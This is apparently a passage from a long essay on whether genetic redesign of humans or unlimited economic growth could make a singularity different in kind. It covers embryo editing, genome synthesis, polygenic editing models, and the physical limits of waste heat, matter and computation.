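Editing an embryo avoids the delivery problem, because there is only one cell to reach. It also changes every descendant who inherits the edited DNA. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had made the first gene-edited babies, twin girls he had tried to make resistant to HIV. He went to prison for three years. About 70 countries now ban pregnancies from edited embryos, according to Kauno diena's *Genetiškai redaguoti kūdikiai*.

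Editing embryos with CRISPR often destroyed large parts of chromosomes, but base editing does less damage. In *Nature* in September 2026, Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported using it on one-cell embryos to change three genes, one of them linked to high cholesterol. In some experiments the change appeared in every cell of every embryo, according to Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*. But the editor also caused some large deletions and altered other places in the genome, in ways that differed from cell to cell within an embryo. Embryos with high levels of some editors stopped developing. Egli concluded that nobody can yet edit embryos safely.

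In *Off Target*, a Hastings Center essay on an earlier draft of the study, two bioethicists argued that the team had not used the most sensitive test for unintended changes, so the true number might be higher. They also noted that the company funding the next phase of the research advertises on the subway with the slogan "have a better baby".

Few couples need embryo editing to avoid passing on a genetic disease. If one parent has one copy of a dominant mutation, about half of the couple's embryos do not inherit it. If both parents carry one copy of a recessive mutation, three-quarters of their embryos will not have the disease. Doctors can test the embryos and choose a healthy one. In rare cases, such as when both parents have sickle-cell disease, every embryo is affected. The Stanford law professor Hank Greely, quoted in TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*, therefore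 thinks editing would help a tiny fraction of people.

Screening works less well in practice than these proportions suggest, because IVF yields few embryos. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a woman with an inherited condition that leads to bowel cancer. After several rounds of IVF, she and her husband had one embryo without the mutation, and she miscarried. They have since invested in Origin Genomics, a New York start-up that wants to edit embryos with such mutations, and donated three of their own embryos to its research. American law currently bars the FDA from considering a trial of embryo editing.

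### Writing genomes

In 2010 Craig Venter's research institute gave a bacterium a complete synthetic genome of about a million letters, nearly all copied from a natural one. The team then tried to design the smallest genome that could support a living cell. Their first design, which relied mainly on existing knowledge of biology, failed. After testing which genes the cell could do without, they produced a working version in 2016. It had 473 genes and was the simplest genome anyone had built, but the team did not know what 149 of those genes, nearly a third, did.

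Larger projects have mostly rewritten existing genomes without changing what they do. Jason Chin's group in Cambridge synthesised the four-million-letter genome of the bacterium *E. coli* in 2019. Chin now leads the Synthetic Human Genome Project, which began in 2025 with £10 million from the Wellcome charity. It aims to make one human chromosome in five to ten years, but making a whole genome should take decades, according to Wellcome's *Researchers take first steps to creating synthetic human genomes*. The chosen chromosome holds about 2 per cent of human DNA (University of Kent's *New project to pioneer the principles of human genome synthesis*), making it about 15 times as long as the *E. coli* genome. In December 2025 the team reported a first step, moving human chromosomes into mouse cells and back without damage (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Transplant of human chromosomes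 marks first step in genome synthesis project*, 2025).

Researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University got closer to designing a genome in 2025, when they used AI models to propose complete genomes for a virus that infects only bacteria. The natural virus's genome, which served as their template, has about 5,400 letters and 11 genes. Of roughly 300 designs they tested, 16 worked, and some differed from any known virus. This goes well beyond copying, but most of the designs failed, and a human genome is more than half a million times as long as the virus's.

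### What ten edits might do

Most common diseases are polygenic, meaning that many genetic variants each affect them, usually slightly. Height is the best-studied polygenic trait. Geneticists have linked about 12,000 places in the genome to it, and a common variant at one of them typically changes height by about a millimetre or less.

Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, calculated how editing ten such sites in an embryo would affect disease risk. In their model everyone has a liability to each disease, an unobservable score that combines genetic and environmental risk. Scores follow a bell curve, and people whose score passes a threshold get the disease. If 10 per cent of people develop type 2 diabetes, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. Editing a site so that both copies are the safer version lowers the average by 2*pβ*, where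 *p* is the share of copies in the population that are the risky version and *β* is how much each risky copy adds to the score. For diabetes, the ten edits together lower the average by about 1.6 standard deviations. The threshold is then 2.88 standard deviations above the average of edited people, and only 0.2 per cent of them would pass it.

| Disease | Lifetime risk without editing | With ten edits | With ten edits that have half the expected effect |
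|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | Under 0.6% | About 1.9% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% | About 0.3% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% | About 1.9% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% | About 1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% | About 12% |

The last column applies their formula with the fall in liability halved, which is how they allow for an environment that changes the effects of genes. Because few people are at the far end of a bell curve, a modest error in the size of the shift makes a large difference to the risk. The edits would still help a great deal, but the risk of diabetes would be nine times higher than in the main forecast.

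The gains for diabetes and heart disease are so large because the model uses rare protective variants. If the risky version makes up 98 per cent of copies, nearly everyone benefits from replacing both. With a *β* of 0.1, editing such a site lowers the average by 0.196, compared with 0.06 at a site where the risky version makes up only 30 per cent. Choosing among embryos could not produce gains this large, since a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one standard deviation.

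The evidence is also weakest for rare variants. If 1 per cent of copies of a gene carry a protective variant, about one person in 10,000 inherits it from both parents, or some 800,000 people alive today. Only about 80 people would have two copies of each of two such variants, and probably nobody would have two copies of each of three. An embryo edited to carry several of these variants would have a combination that no doctor has ever observed in an adult.

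Visscher and colleagues assume that the effects of variants add up. Most research on common variants supports this, but they acknowledge that harmful interactions between rare ones could have gone unnoticed. They also assume that each variant causes the disease rather than sitting close to one that does, although geneticists have identified very few causal variants with certainty. If the two most important of the ten sites for heart disease were not causal, the fall in risk would shrink from 32-fold to 9.5-fold. (A 32-fold fall from 6 per cent would leave a risk nearer 0.2 than 0.1 per cent.) They do not claim that anyone could make the edits now, but think tens or hundreds of precise edits might become possible in about 30 years.

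Many genes also have several effects. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, which is why the variant is common in parts of Africa. Visscher and colleagues warn that removing variants that raise the risk of one disease could raise the risk of another or harm an embryo's development, through effects that are not yet known.

In the same issue of *Nature*, Carmi, Greely and Mitchell (2025) replied in *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* that the technology involves considerable risk and uncertain benefits. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Eugenics in Nature* criticised the journal for publishing the model at all and complained that even the reply did not mention eugenics. Visscher and colleagues do discuss eugenics, including Nazi mass murder and forced sterilisation elsewhere, and argue that voluntary treatment with neutral counselling would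 be different. Another danger is that, by their own figures, inequality in disease risk would grow until more than half of the population had edited genomes. For now, the safety objection is the stronger one. The model gives a good idea of what perfect editing could do if its assumptions held, but it is not evidence that anyone should try it.

### Which obstacles greater intelligence could remove

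Greater intelligence would probably help most where the data already exist. Millions of people have given researchers their DNA and medical records, and a better analyst could do much more to separate the variants that cause disease from nearby ones. It could also design gene editors that make fewer unintended changes and particles that carry them to organs besides the liver. Origin Genomics is already testing editors designed with the help of AI.

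Some knowledge has to come from new observations, because reasoning about existing records cannot directly reveal what happens to people with a combination of variants that nobody has. A machine could simulate the cell instead, but the simulation would need checking, and the 149 genes of unknown function in Venter's bacterium suggest that biologists are far from having a reliable one. Experiments on cells and animals would provide some of the missing knowledge.

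The slowest part is waiting for people to grow old. If the first embryos edited against Alzheimer's disease became babies in 2055, they would turn 80 in 2135. Rare harms also take many children to detect. If none of 3,000 edited children had a particular harm, researchers could be about 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than one in a thousand. Some harms might appear only in the next generation, and the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) notes that monitoring could span generations. Researchers can shorten the wait when there is a reliable early sign. Cholesterol, for example, can be measured in childhood, and a few people who naturally lack a working copy of *PCSK9*, one of the genes Egli's team edited, have very low cholesterol and seem healthy. Researchers have no similar sign for most mental traits.

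Gene editing in adults is much easier to test. Sickle-cell patients know within a year or so whether their attacks of pain have stopped, and they can decide for themselves whether to take the risk. Visscher and colleagues accept that editing adults may be the better option if it becomes cheap and safe.

Neither an embryo nor its descendants can consent to editing. Parents make other choices for children who do not yet exist, so the lack of consent does not rule out editing, but it makes it reasonable to demand a higher standard of safety. Katie Hasson, who runs the Center for Genetics and Society, told NPR that some investors in embryo editing want mass-produced, genetically engineered humans. Cathy Tie, the founder of Origin Genomics, says she is interested only in healthy children. Intelligence cannot settle whether society should allow enhancement, but a very capable machine could make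 it easier for someone to do it without permission.

### Designers who redesign themselves

Advocates can accept all of these delays and still argue that control of the genome would be new in kind. Farming and steam changed what people could do, but inventors still inherited much the same brains as before. If people learned to redesign those brains, people with the new brains could improve the design further. For this reason, Vinge included biological improvement of the brain among his four routes to a singularity.

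Sceptics reply that humans have long been changing their own bodies. Cooking seems to have allowed our ancestors to evolve smaller teeth and guts. After people in Europe, Africa and the Middle East began keeping dairy animals, genetic variants spread that let adults digest milk, and about a third of the world's adults can now do so. Culture can also change bodies without changing genes. The average height of Dutch men rose from about 165 centimetres in the 1860s to about 183 today, mainly because of better food and health. David Liu, whose Harvard laboratory developed base editing, likewise sees editing genes to treat terrible disease as part of the human drive to "create better futures for our children" (Harvard Gazette's *The healing power of gene therapy* (2026)).

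These examples are good evidence that changing the human body is not new. They are weaker against the argument about design, because nobody who kept cattle was trying to alter human digestion. Eugenicists did try to shape human heredity, and caused terrible harm, but they used the breeder's old method of deciding who could reproduce. Heritable editing would let people choose particular changes, including some that no human population has ever had. Visscher and colleagues think future people with very different minds and bodies might hold very different values, which no dietary change is known to have caused.

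Genome editing could pass the inventor test only by greatly changing the mind; lowering someone's cholesterol would not affect who does the inventing. The mind is among the hardest things to edit because intelligence involves thousands of variants with tiny effects. In 2018, scores based on the DNA of more than a million people explained only about a tenth of the variation in test performance, and part of that came from the families people grew up in rather than from their own genes. The feedback loop would also be slow, because redesigned children would have to grow up and train before they could improve the design. Each round would take 20 years or more, while AI companies release new models several times a year.

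Even the genetic change might not last. If someone with ten edits, each in both copies of the gene, has children with an unedited partner who has none of the protective variants, each child inherits one copy of all ten. If the children and grandchildren also choose such partners, the grandchildren inherit five on average and the great-grandchildren two or three. A redesign of the genome would therefore fade within a few generations unless most families adopted it or each generation chose it again, whereas farming became harder to abandon as the population it fed grew.

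## What "limitless" could mean

Someone could accept that machines have limits on how they assemble matter or reproduce themselves, and still expect a civilisation with such machines to be limitless for practical purposes. "Limitless" has at least three meanings. It can mean that nothing bounds what people could produce, that bounds exist but are too far away to matter, or only that everyone could have as much as they liked of ordinary things such as food, housing, travel and medicine.

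### Heat on a finite planet

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only if it gets hotter. Steady growth in energy use must therefore warm the planet eventually, even if the energy comes from fusion plants that emit no carbon dioxide.

The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), calculated how soon this would happen if energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year. That is close to the historical rate and conveniently gives a tenfold increase every century. (An earlier version of the argument, *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), on his blog Do the Math, gave a rate of 2.9 per cent for the United States since 1650.) In his formula, the planet's radiating temperature depends on the fourth root of the heat it must shed, which is absorbed sunlight, about 240 watts per square metre, plus waste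 heat. The table applies the formula to present waste heat, which *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts at 0.04 watts per square metre.

| Years of growth at 2.3% | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming from waste heat alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.01°C |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.1°C |
| 200 | 4 | 1°C |
| 300 | 40 | 10°C |
| 400 | 400 | 71°C |

Waste heat is now trivial compared with the 2.7 watts per square metre that people have added through greenhouse gases. But Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6°C could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and that 12°C could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people. Warming from waste heat would exceed both thresholds within about 310 years, and the average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water soon after the period the table covers.

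Better engineering would not delay this for long. Cutting waste heat to a tenth would delay it by one century. Solar panels add less heat, because they mostly collect sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. But perfect panels covering the whole planet would supply only about 10,000 times as much power as people use today, and growth at 2.3 per cent would reach that limit in four centuries too.

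Murphy uses the calculation to illustrate how absurd it is to extend past growth blindly, and he expects energy use to stop growing much sooner. In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Abbot and Malani (2025) calculate that if population stopped growing while income per head and energy efficiency kept improving at recent rates, energy use would grow by only 0.53 per cent a year, and the planet would stay habitable for another 1,500 to 2,000 years. In their fuller model, the heat limit arrives in less than a century or never, depending largely on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. They also point out that the limit does not apply to heat released away from Earth.

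A singularity would bring the heat limit closer. If energy use doubled every year, which is roughly how fast Binder calculated that a fully automated economy could expand, waste heat would warm the Earth by 10°C in about ten years and bring it to boiling point in fourteen. Growth that fast would make the heat limit a near-term problem unless most industry left the planet within a decade.

### More economies than atoms

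If industry does leave, the next limit is the amount of matter within reach. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky supposes that the world economy grows by 2 per cent a year for 8,200 years, which is less time than people have been farming. The economy would then be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. A generous estimate of the Milky Way's mass, treated as if it were all hydrogen, gives about 5 × 10^69 atoms, so each atom would have to support five or six economies the size of today's world economy.

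Karnofsky also calculated that an economy that doubled every year would reach the same limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it within 20 years. Growth at either rate would have to end sooner, because nothing travels faster than light. In 250 years, settlers could reach at most a few hundred thousand of the galaxy's 100 billion or more stars.

The speed of light also prevents resources from growing at a steady percentage rate for long. If settlers moved outwards in every direction at the speed of light, *c*, the matter within their reach after *t* years would be (4π/3)*c*³*ρt*³, where *ρ* is its average density. Because this amount grows with the cube of time, its yearly growth rate is 3/*t*, which falls to 2 per cent after 150 years and 0.2 per cent after 1,500. Between the years 10,000 and 11,000, the region within reach would grow by a third, while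 an economy growing at 2 per cent a year would become 400 million times larger.

In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) looked for assumptions generous enough to let steady growth continue. They imagined turning all the galaxy's mass into about 4 × 10^40 people who needed no food or air and each produced a million dollars' worth of value a year. Over 100,000 years, this would be an average return of 0.08 per cent a year on everything humanity could invest now. If each person produced as much as the whole world does today, the return would rise only to 0.1 per cent.

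Even the cube overstates what is available over billions of years, because the universe's accelerating expansion is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) maps the part that people could still influence, which cosmologists call the affectable universe. By the figures in *A Map of the Universe*, the observable universe holds about 6 × 10^22 stars, but signals sent from Earth will only ever reach about 2 × 10^21 of them, or one in thirty. A civilisation that spread quickly might not remain one economy. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) finds that if it expanded at more than 26 per cent of the speed of light, signals from most of the volume it finally occupied could never reach home.

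So an economy cannot literally be limitless if present physics is even roughly right. It is harder to say whether the limits are too distant to matter. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky addresses the objection that people can worry about this in a few thousand years. That objection is reasonable if growth stays at 2 per cent a year, but it fails for a singularity, because an economy that doubled every month would go through thousands of years of ordinary growth in a decade or two.

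### The energy cost of thinking

A civilisation of machine researchers might spend most of its energy on computing, which has its own limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. Here *T* is the absolute temperature, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. If computers used all the sunlight that reaches the Earth to erase bits at this minimum energy per bit, they could erase about 6 × 10^37 bits a second.

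This is an enormous number, but steady improvement would exhaust the possible efficiency gains fairly quickly. Suppose today's computers use a million times the minimum energy. Closing that gap would take about twenty doublings in efficiency, or 50 years at one doubling every two and a half years.

Landauer's limit is less strict than the limit on waste heat. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature, so a computer in deep space could erase about a hundred times as many bits with the same energy as one at room temperature. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid most erasure by copying out its answer and then running its steps backwards. Nobody has built a useful computer of this kind, and it would still have to erase its errors. Storage is also finite. Sandberg and Manheim estimate that the region people could reach in 100,000 years could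 hold at most 10^134 bits.

### Whether value can grow without matter

Economists have a good reply to much of this, which is that output measures value, not weight or energy. Abbot and Malani give the example of a play that television lets millions of people watch instead of hundreds, so the same land and actors produce far more output. People can also shift their spending to things that use fewer resources. Between 1965 and 2020, output per unit of energy rose by about 1.2 per cent a year. If that continued, income per head could grow at the same rate with a constant population and no increase in energy use.

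Much depends on how long growth could continue. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) concludes that 2 per cent growth will reach the planet's limit within a few centuries at best, even with fusion power, unless output largely decouples from energy use. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* similarly finds that growth can last only if people deal with the waste heat. If energy efficiency improved by 1.2 per cent a year for a thousand years, each dollar of output would need about a 150,000th of the energy it needs now. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80 to 90 per cent efficient, and that the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light.

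Murphy also objects on economic grounds. Suppose half of the economy depends on physical resources when their use stops growing, and the rest keeps total output growing at 2.3 per cent. The physical part would shrink to 5 per cent of the economy after a century and 0.5 per cent after two. Food, energy and materials would be almost free, which Murphy finds absurd because one rich person could buy up the supply and raise the price. He concludes that prices would stop falling and growth would end.

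This is less absurd than Murphy thinks. Food has fallen from around half of household spending in the nineteenth century to roughly a tenth in the richest countries, and nobody has bought up the supply. But that happened while farmers could grow more whenever the price rose. With a fixed supply, the argument depends on whether there is comfortably more than people need. The economist Noah Smith criticised an earlier version of Murphy's case on his blog, Noahpinion, but agreed that exponential growth cannot continue forever.

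In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky makes assumptions very favourable to the economists. He imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as the world now produces in a year, that a person could live a whole year of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy could be such a person. At 2 per cent annual growth, the economy would outgrow even this after about 9,150 years. (He counted ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this only brings the date forward by about a century.) He accepts that this does not prove such growth impossible, but it shows that anyone who expects it is relying on experiences unlike anything people have known.

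Sandberg and Manheim argue that valuing something requires a brain or machine made of matter, and that a physical system can distinguish only a finite number of outcomes. On their assumptions, value therefore has an upper bound, even if that bound is much larger than any bound on goods.

### What stays scarce

These calculations best support the modest meaning of "limitless". The average American uses energy at a rate of 9 or 10 kilowatts, counting fuel and industry as well as electricity. If ten billion people each used energy at 10 kilowatts, the total would be between five and six times current world use, and the waste heat would warm the Earth by about 0.05°C. A rich country's standard of living is therefore physically possible for everybody, provided that the energy comes from clean sources and the materials are recycled.

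In "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren" (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people in advanced countries would be four to eight times better off and might work 15 hours a week. Incomes have grown about as much as he expected, but full-time workers still commonly work 35 to 40 hours. Keynes had noticed one possible reason. People feel some needs whatever their neighbours have, but feel others only because they want to be ahead of their neighbours, and he thought this second kind might never be satisfied.

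In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on other people not having them. If everyone in a crowd stands on tiptoe, nobody sees any better. A machine could give every child an excellent education, but it couldn't put more than a tenth of them in the top tenth of the class.

Particular places are scarce for a different reason. Suppose ten houses overlook a bay and a hundred families want one. If every family becomes a thousand times richer, the price of the houses rises about a thousandfold, and ninety families still go without. Builders with complete control of matter could make a perfect copy of the bay somewhere else, which would satisfy the families who want the view but not those who want the village where their grandparents lived.

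The supply of human attention can't increase much either. Giving someone an hour of undivided attention takes an hour, so people cannot on average receive more of it than they give. A singer can perform for millions at once but cannot get to know them. Software companions could supply as much conversation as anyone wanted, and some people would accept them as a substitute, but others would want to matter to someone who could have chosen to be elsewhere.

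Security depends on what rivals can do. If two hostile states each became a hundred times better at making weapons, neither would necessarily be safer, and both might be in more danger. More production helps only if it makes defence cheaper than attack. States with closed machine economies would have less reason to fight over oil or farmland, but they could still compete for the best orbits, and each would have to worry about what the other's factories were building.

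Abundance could therefore remove poverty without ending competition. That falls short of "limitless", but ending poverty would matter far more to most people than whether the number of atoms in the galaxy eventually limits growth.

### A passage to a plateau

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term technological maturity for the point at which a civilisation has nearly the highest feasible productivity and control over nature. He has also conjectured that if research never effectively stops, people or their successors will eventually obtain every important capability that is physically possible, after which there would be little left to invent.

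If Bostrom is right, a singularity would be a short, steep climb between two levels rather than the start of endless acceleration. The explosion Karnofsky describes also ends in technological maturity, and the collected edition of his essays on Cold Takes suggests that the result could be a "stable, galaxy-wide civilization". A mature civilisation's techniques would hardly change. It could still grow by settling more stars, but the volume it could reach would grow no faster than the cube of time.

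A civilisation could not easily tell that it had reached technological maturity, since running out of ideas would look much the same as having nothing left to discover. People have also declared limits too early, as Smith, Malthus and Ricardo did with land. The heat limit is more reliable than the land limit was because it applies to every source of energy, including undiscovered ones. But it covers only energy used on Earth, and it does not measure how much people might still learn.

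Earlier revolutions also moved limits outwards. On Roodman's figures, world product has grown about 46,000-fold since 10,000 BC. Energy use on Earth can grow only about a hundredfold before waste heat alone adds 1°C of warming. Output and energy are different quantities, but the comparison suggests that people who stayed on Earth might have less room left for physical expansion than they have already used. The Sun's total output is about 20 trillion times what people use now. Capturing much of it would be a far larger step than the move from wood to coal, but the same kind of step, from one source of energy to a larger one.

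The best argument for a difference in kind is that a revolution ending in technological maturity would leave no room for another, whereas farming left room for industry and industry left room for computers. Such a revolution would not have to be a singularity, however, because Bostrom's definition of technological maturity doesn't specify how quickly it is reached. Human researchers might reach it after another ten thousand years of work.
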